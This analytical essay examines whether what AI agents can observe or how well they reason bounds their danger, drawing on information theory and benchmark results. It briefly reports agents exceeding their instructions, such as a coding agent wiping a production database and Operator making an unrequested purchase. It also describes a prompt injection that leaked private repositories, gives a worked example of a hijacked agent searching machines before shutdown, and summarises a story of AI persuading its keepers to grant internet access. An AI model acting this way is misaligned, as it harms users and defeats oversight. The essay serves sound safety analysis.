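# Context breadth and reasoning depth as limits on the danger of autonomous AI agents

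## What are context breadth and reasoning depth?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop and acts on a computer through software tools. Its context breadth is how much of its surroundings it can observe and keep in mind, and its reasoning depth is how far it can work out consequences from the information it has. Both affect how useful the agent is and how much harm it could do. People debating dangerous AI have often focused on reasoning depth, which they usually call intelligence. A less familiar view is that an agent's danger depends mainly on its context breadth. Testing this view requires distinguishing both properties from action scope, which is the set of changes the agent may make.

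### The agent loop

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) defines agentic computing as a process in which the user states a task in ordinary language and the model repeatedly calls tools until the task is complete. For example, an employee back from a trip to Lisbon might ask an AI office assistant to file the expenses.

The assistant consists of a language model and an ordinary program around it. The program first assembles a text containing standing instructions, the employee's request and a description of each tool. A tool is a function that the program runs when the model calls it. This assistant has tools for searching mail, searching and opening files, and submitting expense claims. The model reads the text and writes a reply. If the reply is a tool call, say a mail search for "Lisbon receipt", the program runs the search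 under the employee's account and adds the results to the text. The model then rereads the whole text, including the new results, and writes its next reply. Over several replies, it might open the hotel invoice, look up the travel policy on the shared drive, submit the claim, read the confirmation and report back.

Models read and write in tokens. A token is usually estimated at about three quarters of an English word, though AI Toolbox, a third-party guide, puts recent models from Anthropic nearer to 0.555 words per token. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can take in at once. Anthropic's developer guide *Context windows* compares it to a working memory, separate from the text used in training. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists a window of one million tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest public models. That is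 about 555,000 words at AI Toolbox's rate.

Each search result and opened file takes up space in the context window, because every turn includes the earlier ones. On a long task, the program may replace the history with a summary, which is called compaction, or the agent may write notes to a file and read them later. Both methods lose some detail. The agent also tends to become less reliable as the window fills, which engineers call context rot.

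### Reachable and held information

Breadth has two parts. Reachable information is everything the agent's tools and permissions let it read, whether or not it does so. Held information is what the agent has in its context window, or can recover from its own notes, when it makes a decision.

Information can be reachable for the office assistant without being held, or the reverse. Suppose the travel policy caps hotels at €180 a night and the assistant can open the policy with its file tool. If it never does and claims €240, the cap was reachable but not held. The same is true if it read the policy forty steps earlier but the summary of those steps left out the cap.

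It is just as ordinary for the assistant's context to hold information that its tools can't access. The employee might paste in a message from a manager's mailbox, which the tools can't open, or an administrator might revoke access to the payroll folder after the assistant has read a file there. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) proposes a scheme for the second situation. Because information remains in the context after the permission to read it ends, a session that has accessed sensitive data stays labeled as having done so until someone discards the context.

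An owner can set the reachable information in advance through permissions, which limit what the agent can look up for itself. Held information is harder to control because it depends on which searches the model happens to run, and the agent bases its next decision on it. A bigger context window increases how much information the agent can hold but doesn't change its permissions.

### Reasoning depth, ability and effort

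Now suppose the assistant has all the relevant information. The hotel invoice includes a dinner, and the travel policy provides a daily meal allowance that excludes meals on the hotel bill. A shallow reasoner copies both amounts into the form, while a deeper one works out from the same information that this would charge for the dinner twice. The same skill can also be less welcome. A good enough reasoner might infer from a law firm's invoice, two executives' flights to one city and a sudden hiring freeze that the company is about to be sold, even though no file contains that information.

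Reasoning depth depends on the model's ability, which comes from training, and on how much thinking the operator allows per decision. Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and a reasoning-effort setting controls how much. Docker lists such settings for the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models that its agent software can use. Anthropic's guide *Effort* describes five levels, from "low" to "max".

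A higher effort setting only partly makes up for a less able model. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 at its lower settings often outperforms earlier models at "xhigh", the second-highest setting. On Claude Fable 5.2, most of the gain from raising effort comes by "high", the middle of the five levels, and improvement beyond that is uneven. An operator who moves to a newer model but keeps effort low may therefore still get deeper reasoning than before.

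The effort setting can change breadth as well as depth. At lower effort the models make fewer and terser tool calls, and Anthropic warns that its small model Claude Haiku 5.5, working from long agent prompts, is more likely to skip a search or a check at "low". An agent that thinks less will therefore often have read less too. Thinking tokens also count toward the context window, so they compete for space with what the agent reads. A later version of Anthropic's *Context windows* adds that whether thinking from earlier turns stays there depends on the model. Test-time compute, the computation spent while a model works on a task, includes both reading and thinking. So an experiment that lowers effort has probably changed breadth as well, unless the experimenters fixed what the agent reads.

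### Seeing and doing

Reading a mailbox and sending mail from it are different permissions. An assistant that could read every file in the company but write to none could learn a great deal, but it could change things only through what it told people. An assistant with only the expense tool would see almost nothing but could still pay out money wrongly. Some tools both read and act. For example, opening a web page also sends a request to an outside server, and the address can contain private data.

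Large platforms already grade these powers. Parkinson and colleagues cite Amazon's cloud service, AWS, which classes every action as List, Read, Tagging, Write or Permissions management. But agents tend to receive the powers in bundles. In their running example, a coding assistant connects to GitHub, a site where programmers keep code in repositories. The user signs in with a classic access token, a kind of password unrelated to the tokens that models read. If that token has GitHub's broad "repo" scope, the assistant can use about 40 tools on every repository the user can access, and 16 of those tools can make changes. Summarising the open issues of one repository requires two read-only tools. Such a grant goes far beyond least privilege, the rule that a program gets only the access its current task needs.

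When an agent with that kind of access does damage, bundling can also make it hard to tell whether the cause was how much the agent could see or how much it could do.

### What counts as danger

Danger here means expected harm. For each way an agent can do harm, multiply the probability by the size of the harm, then add up the results:

$$D = \sum_i p_i h_i$$

The sum runs over four routes: the agent errs, someone hijacks it, its own user misuses it, or it pursues goals of its own.

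Errors are the most familiar route. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) describes how a coding system wiped a production database despite explicit instructions to change nothing, and how OpenAI's agent Operator made a purchase when the user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. Hijacking usually works by prompt injection, in which someone plants text in material the agent reads and the agent mistakes it for instructions. Parkinson and colleagues cite a case in which an instruction planted in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them. An example of misuse would be an employee asking the office assistant to find a colleague's medical records. The last route, an agent with aims that nobody gave it, is the main worry in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which focuses on systems that act to preserve themselves.

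These harms differ enormously in size. *The Loss of Control Playbook* classifies the database and purchase cases as "deviation" and reserves "loss of control" for events above about $1.4 billion. Expected harm includes both categories, but the real cases above are among the smallest, and applying their lessons to catastrophes requires a further argument.

Neither breadth nor depth measures disposition, which is what an agent tends to do with the information, skill and powers it has. Given equal ability and the same files and tools, one assistant may refuse the request for medical records while another complies. In *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (2023), Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues called these tendencies a system's propensities. They gave the example of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, which usually declined to write harmful content although users could trick it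 into doing so. Swapping a weak model for a strong one changes disposition along with ability, which complicates comparisons between models.

### Earlier ways of drawing the line

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) classifies methods for limiting what a powerful AI can do, and the reading-group post *Superintelligence 13* summarises the scheme. "Boxing" limits the system's interaction with the outside world, either physically or by restricting what information gets out. "Stunting" limits the system's intellectual faculties or its access to information, so the term covers limits on both reasoning depth and context breadth.

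Bostrom did not trust the two kinds of limit equally, and he thought it imprudent to make lack of information the main check on a superintelligence. He argued that even one with data only on peptide chemistry could infer much about human science and its instruments from what the data included and left out. He mentioned limits on hardware and on particular cognitive faculties, which are mostly limits on depth, as auxiliary measures. These points concern a mind far beyond human level and may not apply to an office assistant.

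Sharkey and colleagues instead distinguish capabilities from affordances, which are the resources and opportunities for affecting the world that a system has available, such as an internet connection. Absolute capabilities are what the system could do given any hypothetical set of affordances. Contextual capabilities are what it can do right now. Reachable capabilities also include what it could do after obtaining more affordances from its current situation. For example, six-digit addition is a reachable capability for a model that cannot add six-digit numbers itself but can browse the web, because it can find a calculator there.

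Sharkey and colleagues treat absolute capabilities and affordances as independent axes and say the need for auditing rises along both. But they add that the axes may become correlated at high levels of ability, since thieves will want such systems and the systems may be able to copy themselves to outside computers. A capable system with only a terminal for talking to researchers might also persuade them to give it internet access.

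Context breadth covers both information a system can reach, which acts roughly like an affordance, and information it holds, which acts roughly like a capability. Web access is an affordance, but the contents of the prompt and of any attached database are part of the system and change its absolute capabilities. For example, a model that can't use hacking software may learn how from documentation in its prompt. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* makes a similar split. It names intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness as the three pillars of dangerous agency, all of them necessary, and places observation under affordances and memory under intelligence.

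*The Loss of Control Playbook* comes closest to favouring limits on access, since it recommends acting on deployment context, affordances and permissions. It does so because researchers do not agree on which capabilities lead to loss of control, or at what thresholds. This disagreement makes access easier to regulate today, but it does not mean that access matters more.

### The claim and its rival

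One hypothesis is that context breadth limits an agent's danger more than raw intelligence does. The rival hypothesis is that intelligence is the limiting factor, because information is plentiful but the ability to use it is scarce. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) found very little work on how risk grows with an agent's affordances or with the ability of its underlying model.

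*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that superhuman performance does not by itself make a system dangerous, and that a fairly limited system can become highly consequential if it is widely deployed or given a critical role. This gives a reason to doubt that danger depends on intelligence alone, but it does not yet show that it depends on breadth, because a critical role gives a system power to act as well as a wide view.

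Better evidence comes from varying one property while holding the other constant. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026) reports such an experiment, with 10,000 agent turns at three capability levels, with and without carefully engineered context.

| Capability | Defect rate without engineered context | Defect rate with engineered context |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 98.44% | 52.13% |
| Mid | 49.79% | 0.54% |
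| Strong | 48.98% | 0.84% |

Adding context removed nearly all of a mid-level agent's defects, while upgrading it to a strong model without that context lowered the defect rate by less than one percentage point. This suggests that breadth is the limit. But for a weak agent without engineered context, moving up to the mid level helped about as much as adding the context. The limiting property therefore depends on where the agent starts. A better model and a fuller context have no common unit, so it makes sense to compare them over the range of models and permissions that an operator would realistically choose between.

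*MLS-Bench* (2026), a test of AI systems on machine-learning research, provides some evidence against the importance of added context. Agents received a web search tool, detailed derivations from earlier papers or background from textbooks. The gains were generally modest and went to the stronger models, and ordinary rounds of trial and improvement easily matched them. A plausible way to reconcile this with the evidence in favor of context is that engineered context supplies facts about the particular job, which a model cannot produce by reasoning, whereas a trained model already partly knows textbook theory.

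Both experiments measured the quality of work, which is not always a guide to danger. Broader context lowers the probability of error, as when the office assistant finds the €180 cap, but it also gives a hijacker more to steal. Because breadth can lower one term in the formula and raise another, we can't tell from improved performance alone whether more information adds to expected harm.

The strongest evidence that context breadth matters more than reasoning depth would be cases where giving an agent access to more information, without changing its model or the actions it can take, increased the harm from hijacking or misuse more than a better model did. Evidence that restricting context still limits harm as models improve would also support this claim. If harm instead rose with model ability while access stayed fixed, that would strongly support the rival claim that reasoning depth matters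 more, especially if models that reason well can work out information their operators withheld.

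## Does theory say that observation limits what an agent can do?

Results from decision theory and information theory set an upper bound on what an agent can achieve with a given amount of observation. The bound applies to effects that depend on the state of the world, such as finding and copying a particular file, but not to crude destruction. The theory doesn't establish how close a real agent comes to the bound.

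### The value of a free look

Suppose the office assistant has to pay a supplier and finds two bank accounts on record, one of them out of date. If it pays the one more likely to be current, it has a 70% chance of being right. If it first reads the supplier's latest letter, which gives the current account, it is right every time, a gain of 30 percentage points.

Decision theorists describe this as a decision under partial observation. The agent can't see the state of its surroundings, X, directly. It sees an observation, O, that depends on X, and uses it to revise the probability it gives each possible state. It then picks the action a with the highest expected payoff u(a, X). Its best expected payoffs without and with the observation are

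$$V_{\text{blind}}=\max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a,X)], \qquad V_{\text{sighted}}=\mathbb{E}_O\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a,X)\mid O]\Big].$$

The value of information is the difference between an agent's best expected payoff with an observation and without it. I. J. Good, a British statistician, proved in 1967 that this value is never negative for an ideal agent if the observation is free. An agent that has looked can still take the action it would have taken blind, so looking never lowers its best expected payoff. Looking raises that payoff whenever something the agent might see would make a different action better.

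In the early 1950s the American statistician David Blackwell worked out when one source of information is at least as useful as another for every possible task. The first source meets this standard exactly when the second is a garbled copy of it, meaning that someone could produce the second from the first by adding noise or deleting parts. A full server log is therefore at least as useful as a redacted one for any task. But neither a payroll folder nor a network map is a garbled copy of the other, so which makes an agent more capable depends on the task. Context breadth is therefore not really a single quantity, and comparing two agents' breadth gives a clear answer only when one can see everything the other can.

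Good's result also assumes that information is free and the agent is ideal. Real agents use tokens to read, and because of context rot, an irrelevant document can make their next decision worse. The benefit in the theorem goes to whoever sets the agent's goal, who may be a hijacker.

### The Touchette-Lloyd bound

Good's theorem gives the direction of the effect but not its size. In 2000, Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd of MIT derived a limit on the size in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*. Lloyd described the question to MIT News as "How much is the information worth to allow me to do better?"

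They measured uncertainty by entropy. If a system is in state x with probability p(x), its entropy in bits is

$$H(X)=-\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x).$$

When all states are equally likely, this is the number of halvings that reduce the possibilities to one, so eight possibilities make three bits. Controlling a system involves narrowing the range of states in which it can end up. Touchette and Lloyd therefore measured control by the entropy removed, H(X) − H(X′), where X′ is the state after the controller has acted. With A for the controller's action, their bound is

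$$H(X)-H(X') \;\le\; \Delta H_{\text{blind}} + I(X;A).$$

I(X; A) is the mutual information between the state and the action. It equals H(X) − H(X|A), the amount by which learning the controller's action would reduce an outsider's uncertainty about the state. It is zero for a blind controller, whose actions don't depend on the state. ΔH_blind is the most entropy a blind controller could remove with the same set of actions, starting from the most favorable distribution of states. Each bit of mutual information therefore lets a controller remove at most one bit of entropy beyond ΔH_blind.

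The proof groups cases by the action taken. Before the action, the average uncertainty within the groups is H(X) − I(X; A). Within each group, the controller behaves like a blind controller that always takes that action, so it removes at most ΔH_blind from the group's uncertainty. Recombining the groups cannot reduce the uncertainty about the system's final state, so the bound follows.

Touchette and Lloyd's simplest example is a switch that is equally likely to be on or off, with a controller that may flip it or leave it alone. If the controller can't observe the switch, the switch will still be on half the time, whatever the controller does. If it can, it can turn the switch off every time, which removes one bit of uncertainty. Their longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, adds a faulty sensor. A sensor that is wrong one time in ten supplies 0.53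 bits of information, and the controller removes the same amount of uncertainty.

Entropy is an abstract measure of harm. A burglar, for example, wants jewellery and doesn't care how orderly the house is. But according to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021), Delvenne and Sandberg later extended the analysis from entropy to convex cost functions, a broad class that includes squared distance from a target.

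An older relative of the bound is the law of requisite variety, which the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby formulated in the 1950s. It concerns a regulator that tries to keep some outcome steady against disturbances. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives it as

$$V(E) \ge V(D) - V(R) - K,$$

where V(E), V(D) and V(R) are the variety of outcomes, disturbances and available responses, and K is the variety that passive buffering absorbs. With variety counted in bits, a help desk that faces eight kinds of fault (three bits) with two possible responses (one bit) and no buffering must accept at least four different outcomes (two bits). Ashby's formula counts responses, but a regulator with a thousand responses and no idea which fault has occurred is no better off. Principia Cybernetica Web's shorter entry, *Law of Requisite Variety*, covers this with a second reading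 of the law, in which the information available limits how much appropriate selection the regulator can perform.

The two readings fit together through the data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory. If an agent learns about X only through O, and chooses A by thinking about O, then I(X; A) ≤ I(X; O). No calculation on an observation can yield more information about the world than the observation contained. The number of available actions also caps the mutual information, so

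$$I(X;A) \le \min\{\,I(X;O),\ \log_2(\text{number of actions})\,\}.$$

What the agent observes sets the first limit, and its action scope sets the second. Reasoning depth is not part of either limit and affects only how well the agent turns its observations (O) into actions (A).

### One machine in 1,024

Suppose a hijacked agent is looking for a payroll database stored on one of the 1,024 machines in a company's network. It can copy the disks of ten machines before the security team shuts it down. Every machine is equally likely at the start, so the agent has ten bits of uncertainty, and each bit of information halves the number of candidates.

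| Bits of information | Candidates left | Chance of getting the database |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,024 | 1% |
| 3 | 128 | 8% |
| 5 | 32 | 31% |
| 6 | 16 | 63% |
| 7 | 8 | 100% |

After the agent observes b bits, its chance of success is 10 × 2^b / 1,024, up to a maximum of 1. Certain success takes 10 bits. Ten attempts are equivalent to about 3.3 of them, and observation has to supply the other 6.7. Until success is certain, raising the limit from ten machines to twenty helps the agent exactly as much as observing one more bit.

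More reasoning cannot help an agent whose observations contain no information about the question. Suppose the payroll is equally likely to be stored on any of 100 machines, and the agent's context window holds a million tokens of unrelated temperature readings. A weak model has a 1% chance of picking the right machine, and so does the best possible model after a year of thinking, because processing data cannot add information about where the payroll is stored (the data-processing inequality).

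The table assumes that the information arrives evenly. A log that contains the right machine's name half the time and is otherwise blank also supplies five bits on average, but it gives the agent a 50% chance of finding the machine instead of 31%. An agent can therefore still learn which machine is right even if its owner limits the average amount it learns.

### Harm that escapes the bound

If the agent instead wipes all 1,024 machines, it is certain to destroy the payroll database and needs no information to do so. Touchette and Lloyd call such actions dissipative because they send many states to the same one. In the bound, they count towards the blind term. The tutorial *Proof Explained* illustrates this with strings of five binary digits. An action that resets every string to 00000 removes all five bits of entropy, so a controller gains nothing by observing the string first.

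The bound also covers only the removal of disorder. An agent that scrambles records or sends random commands to a factory adds disorder, and no theorem of this kind limits how much it can add without observing anything. The coding system that wiped a production database, one of the real incidents in the previous section, probably needed little beyond permission to delete. Narrowing an agent's view does nothing to prevent this kind of harm, so the owner has to restrict its action scope. Observation matters for targeted harm, such as stealing a chosen secret, blackmailing someone or tampering with accounts in a way that passes an audit.

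Even for targeted harm, a small amount of information can be enough. Suppose a 50-bit password protects a million bits of data, and anyone who enters it can overwrite them all. An agent that guesses blind has about one chance in a quadrillion of getting in, while an agent that has read the password controls the full million bits. This is consistent with the one-bit-for-one-bit rule because ΔH_blind refers to the starting situation most favourable to a blind controller. In one possible starting situation, the password is a fixed string that the controller always enters, so the blind term is already a million bits. *Proof Explained* warns against treating such cases as violations, and shows that the inequality can fail if one compares blind and sighted controllers from the same starting point.

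This matters more to an owner than the theorem itself. A login key in a configuration file takes up a few dozen tokens and may be worth more to a hijacker than everything else the agent reads that day. So the amount of context an agent has is a poor measure of how dangerous it is, and a policy of narrowing its view has to address which information it can reach.

Knowledge from training also counts in the mathematics as information the agent already has, although it is stored in the model's weights and not in the context window. An owner who audits only what the agent has read will therefore underestimate what it knows. If a model has learned that companies usually keep payroll on the finance department's part of the network, and that part has 64 machines, the agent begins four bits ahead, and its chance of success is 16% before it has read anything about this company except the network plan.

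Finally, an agent can gather more information. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) states the bound for a single action based on a single measurement, whereas an agent in a loop acts and measures repeatedly. If it can query the network, what it knows at the start hardly matters, because the limit depends on the information it can reach. Reasoning depth then affects how many queries it needs. A good reasoner asks questions that split the candidates in half, such as which department a group of machines belongs to, and needs seven of them, while a poor one checks the machines one by one and needs about five hundred checks on average. Monitoring is much more likely to catch the poor reasoner.

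### Information that agents leave unused

A controller can fall well short of the bound. In another example from *Proof Explained*, a controller has to match a random five-digit binary string but sees only the first four digits. It guesses the last one and is right half the time. The bound is five bits, one from the blind term and four from what the controller sees, but this controller removes only 2.17 bits. Touchette and Lloyd define a controller's efficiency as the entropy it removes beyond what a blind controller removes, divided by the information it gathers. An efficiency of 1 means that the controller removed one extra bit of entropy for each bit it gathered.

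Encryption is the extreme case, in which reasoning is the agent's only limit. An agent that has an encrypted message and the public key used to encrypt it has, in the sense of information theory, all the information about the message, because only one message fits. It still can't read the message, because finding it would take an impractical amount of computation, which entropy doesn't measure. Showing the agent more of the company's files would help only if one of them contained the private key or the message itself.

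Most situations fall somewhere between the temperature readings, where reasoning doesn't help, and the encrypted message, where reasoning is all the agent lacks. The theory therefore doesn't settle whether breadth or depth limits an agent more. If agents already extract most of the information in their observations, only more observation can make them more capable. If they extract little, a better model could be much more dangerous with the same observations.

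### How much can a superior mind infer from little data?

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008) is the best-known argument that existing minds extract very little from the evidence they have. Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, imagines a future humanity with an average IQ of 140 that sees the stars flicker in a code, one bit per second. Each frame of the message contains about four million bits, and a new frame arrives every ten years. From a few frames, people work out the physics of the universe the signal comes from. They later trick the slow-witted senders into giving them internet access, and then into mixing the vials that build the humans' first nanomachines. For the senders, all this takes three days from the first conversation. Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used only a tiny part of the evidence available, and that a superintelligence watching an apple fall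 through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame.

Yudkowsky accepts that there is a bound. He grants that one more bit can on average rule out at most half of the remaining probability, and that an observer learns nothing from a bit about a quantity uncorrelated with it. He objects that people hear "bounded" and imagine a bound near human performance.

The most thorough reply is *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), by the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal. Two apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about two trillionths of a newton, and a gentle breeze pushes on an apple about ten billion times harder. A video of two falling apples shows them moving in parallel, not towards each other, which if anything counts against the idea that masses attract. The same video could just as well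 come from a camera on an accelerating spaceship, or from a world where the ground pulls on everything equally. Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball and a shielded torsion balance to measure the attraction between objects in a laboratory. The evidence that favoured Einstein over Newton came from Mercury's orbit and from starlight bending near the sun. Titotal's own pictures of an apple and some grass were computer graphics, made by software that does not include general relativity.

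titotal has the stronger argument about the apple. The bound depends on the mutual information between the pixels and the question at issue, which is practically zero for Newton against Einstein, however many megabytes the video takes up. Yudkowsky could answer that he only claimed the theory would be under consideration, and titotal allows that the passage has other readings. Even then, an agent can't act reliably on a hypothesis that its data don't distinguish from a hundred others. This reply doesn't refute the broader claim that people draw far too little from what they see, and titotal concedes that a real AI would have much more to go on than two or three frames. ARIA's *Stress-testing AI Scientists in parallel universes* (2026) proposes testing such inference with invented laws, so that an AI can't rely on what it learned in training.

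Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that small uncertainties grow exponentially in a chaotic system, so a forecaster soon runs out of useful information however well it reasons. Weather simulations, for instance, do worse than historical averages after about ten days. Better instruments extend the forecast only logarithmically. If errors double every day, measuring a thousand times more finely adds ten days to the forecast, and measuring a million times more finely adds twenty. Heninger and Johnson think some human behaviour is probably unpredictable for this reason, which would make people harder to manipulate with precision over long periods. They caution that the statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable even when its path isn't, and that nobody knows how chaotic the brain as a whole is.

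The best answer is that an agent can steer a system without having to predict it. In the forum discussion of the essay, under the heading *The Power of Intelligence*, one reader points out that a skilled pinball player keeps the ball where the flippers can reach it instead of forecasting its path. Another notes that sensitivity to small causes also makes a system easy to steer. A third adds that steering works only while the agent keeps watching and correcting.

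Touchette and Lloyd had already quantified that condition. They studied a simple chaotic equation, the logistic map, in which the range of possible positions stretches by an average factor of 2^λ at each step. If every action available to a controller stretches the range, the controller must gather at least λ bits per step to keep its uncertainty from growing, where λ is the smallest value among those actions. If the range doubles each step, for example, the controller needs one new bit at every step to learn which half of the range the system is in. An agent with modest reasoning ability that keeps observing a chaotic system can therefore control it even when a far more capable agent, given only one observation, couldn't predict it. This suggests that cutting off an agent's feedback may contain it better than limiting how much it reads at the start. Cutting off feedback does less to protect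 people from manipulation, because a manipulator in conversation sees every reply.

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asks about the marginal returns to intelligence, meaning how much being smarter helps with a task when other inputs stay fixed. An air force that has run out of planes gains nothing from more pilots. Amodei's limiting factors include data, the speed of the outside world and the intrinsic complexity of some systems. Particle physicists, for example, have many theories but too few measurements to choose between them, and it isn't clear that superintelligent physicists would do much better, except by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

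The strongest objection comes from that exception, and Amodei makes it himself. He argues that intelligent agents eventually overcome limits that are hard in the short run by finding ways to collect the missing data. He pictures AI in biology as a researcher who designs experiments and invents measuring techniques, rather than as a tool for analysing existing results. He also gives an example of a discovery that was delayed even though the data were available. Biologists had known about CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. This is better evidence for Yudkowsky's view of human inefficiency than the apple, because the delay actually happened.

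But Amodei was writing about the benefits of AI, and his argument assumes an AI with internet access that can order materials and direct laboratory work. An owner can withhold those permissions. So how long a lack of data holds back a brilliant agent depends largely on what it is allowed to do, or can persuade people to do, to get more.

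## Which helps an agent more, extra information or extra reasoning?

Experiments are needed to measure how well real agents use the information they see. The most informative design tests four conditions, pairing less or more information with less or more reasoning. If extra information improves performance by the same number of percentage points at both levels of reasoning, the two gains add. If it helps the better reasoner less, the two factors substitute for each other, and if it helps the better reasoner more, they reinforce each other.

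Few studies test agents in all four conditions: with extra information, with extra reasoning, with both, and with neither. The best one uses hard questions about a fixed library of documents, and a second, less complete one uses known flaws in software. Both date from 2025, and newer models score far higher on both tests, so the scores below are useful for comparing conditions but don't measure what AI can do now.

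### A library that stays the same

BrowseComp, a test from OpenAI, has 1,266 questions whose answers are short and easy to check but very hard to find on the web. A question might ask for the one person who fits five separate clues. Agents taking the test use different search services on a web that keeps changing, so a score depends on the quality of both the model and the search. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) replaces the web with a library of 100,195 documents. It keeps 830 questions for which human annotators confirmed that the library contains all the evidence, about six documents per question. The rest of the library consists of pages that look relevant but don't help.

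The agent sends a query and receives the first 512 tokens of each of the five best-matching documents. The researchers could change what the agent received by swapping the search engine while keeping the model and the library the same. They used BM25, which matches keywords, and Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which matches by meaning. When Chen and colleagues entered the full questions as queries, the top five results contained 1.2% of the needed documents with BM25 and 14.5% with Qwen3-Embedding-8B.

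To vary reasoning, they used gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights and three effort settings. It answered these shares of the questions correctly:

| Reasoning effort | Keyword engine | Meaning-based engine | Gain from the better engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9.5% | 24.9% | 15.4 points |
| Medium | 23.7% | 37.6% | 13.9 points |
| High | 28.7% | 42.9% | 14.2 points |
| Gain from low to high | 19.2 points | 18.0 points | |

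If the gains simply added, the agent with both improvements would answer 9.5 + 15.4 + 19.2 = 44.1% of the questions correctly, which is close to the actual 42.9%. For the smaller gpt-oss-20B, adding the two gains to its starting score of 4.1% predicts about 30%, but it reached 34.6%, so each improvement somewhat increased the gain from the other.

The gains from extra information and extra reasoning are additive only when measured in percentage points. The better engine multiplied the low-effort score by 2.6 but the high-effort score by only 1.5, which makes information and reasoning look like substitutes. Percentage points are the better unit for danger because expected harm is the probability of an attack succeeding times the harm it would do. Raising that probability by ten points adds the same expected harm whether it started at 10% or 30%.

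The difference between 19 points and 15 does not show that reasoning is the stronger factor, because nobody can say whether going from low to high effort is a bigger step than switching search engines. A more serious problem with the experiment is that changing the effort setting also changed the information.

### How effort turns into information

With the keyword engine, the model made about 2 searches per question at low effort and 19 at high effort. The share of the needed documents in its results rose from 8.5% to 35.5%. So the high-effort agent thought for longer, but it also saw about four times as much of the evidence.

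Two of the cells help separate these effects. At low effort with the better engine, the agent found 22.5% of the evidence and got 24.9% of the answers right. At medium effort with the keyword engine, it found 27.0% of the evidence and got 23.7% right. The second agent did no better, despite having slightly more evidence and being able to reason more. If extra reasoning about the evidence it had found helped much, it should have scored higher, so most of the benefit of effort in this experiment seems to have come from searching.

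Reasoning still matters, because the agent uses it to decide what to search for. In a question with several linked clues, the agent may have to work out which company the first clue describes before it can search for the company's founder, so an agent that finds the second document has usually understood the first. A cleaner experiment, which Chen and colleagues did not run, would give the same model the same documents at each effort setting.

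The results do show an effect of model size that the amount of evidence found can't explain alone. At medium effort with the better engine, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B found nearly the same share of the evidence (41.3% and 43.5%), but the larger model answered 37.6% of the questions correctly and the smaller one 29.9%. More thinking time mostly led this agent to read more, whereas a more able model also made better use of what it read.

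### Handing over the right documents

Chen and colleagues also ran an oracle test, in which they put every document that the annotators had marked as evidence into the prompt, so the agent didn't have to search. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that does no extended reasoning before it answers, got 93.5% of the questions right, compared with 14.6% when it had to search with the keyword engine and 35.4% with the better engine. The annotators checked the remaining failures and found that the documents contained the answers, so those errors came from reasoning.

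The jump from 14.6% to 93.5% is far larger than any gain from reasoning effort in the study, but it doesn't prove that agents mainly need more information. The oracle supplied about six documents out of 100,195, and people and software with access to the answers had selected them. Chen and colleagues had given OpenAI's o3 model each question with its answer and told it to find web pages that supported the answer, and annotators had then checked and completed the set. Choosing the right pages is most of the work in answering a question like this, and it was already done before the agent started.

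The library that the searching agents used also contained the oracle's documents, so the test mainly changed what the agent had in its context, and hardly changed what it could access. The exception is that search results showed only the first 512 tokens of each document. For 13.5% of the questions, the answer did not appear in the first 512 tokens of any document containing it, so an agent that saw only search results could not have read it there. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a tool for opening whole documents, its accuracy with the better search engine rose from 35.4% to 43.6%, which still left most of the gap to the 93.5% it scored with the oracle's documents.

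Adding documents without selecting them can lower an agent's score. Chen and colleagues enlarged the library almost a hundredfold, to nearly 9.8 million documents, without choosing the additions to help with the questions. With the meaning-based engine, the score of Qwen3-32B, a smaller model with downloadable weights from the Chinese company Alibaba, fell from 10.4% to 7.1% because some of the new pages pushed useful ones out of the top five. With the keyword engine, its score rose from 3.5% to 5.4%, probably because that engine can better estimate which words are rare from a larger collection. Both changes were much smaller than the effect of the oracle.

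An agent's permissions are therefore a poor guide to how much it will find. Connecting a better search engine to a company's shared drive gives the office assistant no new access, but a similar swap more than doubled GPT-4.1's score. Anyone who hijacked the assistant would also benefit from the better search engine.

### Which models gain most

Chen and colleagues ran the two engines with a range of models, and their results roughly show how the value of information depends on a model's ability.

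| Model | Keyword engine | Meaning-based engine | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 3.5% | 10.4% | 6.9 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% | 20.8 points |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% | 20.6 points |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% | 14.2 points |
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% | 14.2 points |

The weakest model, Qwen3-32B, gained least from a better search engine, probably because it made fewer than one search per question on average. Mid-range models gained most. The strongest models gained less than those, plausibly because they were already making up for a poor engine by searching more than twenty times per question. The pattern isn't perfectly regular (Gemini 2.5 Pro gained only 9.6 points), but it suggests that information and reasoning multiply each other's effects for weaker models and start to substitute for each other for stronger ones.

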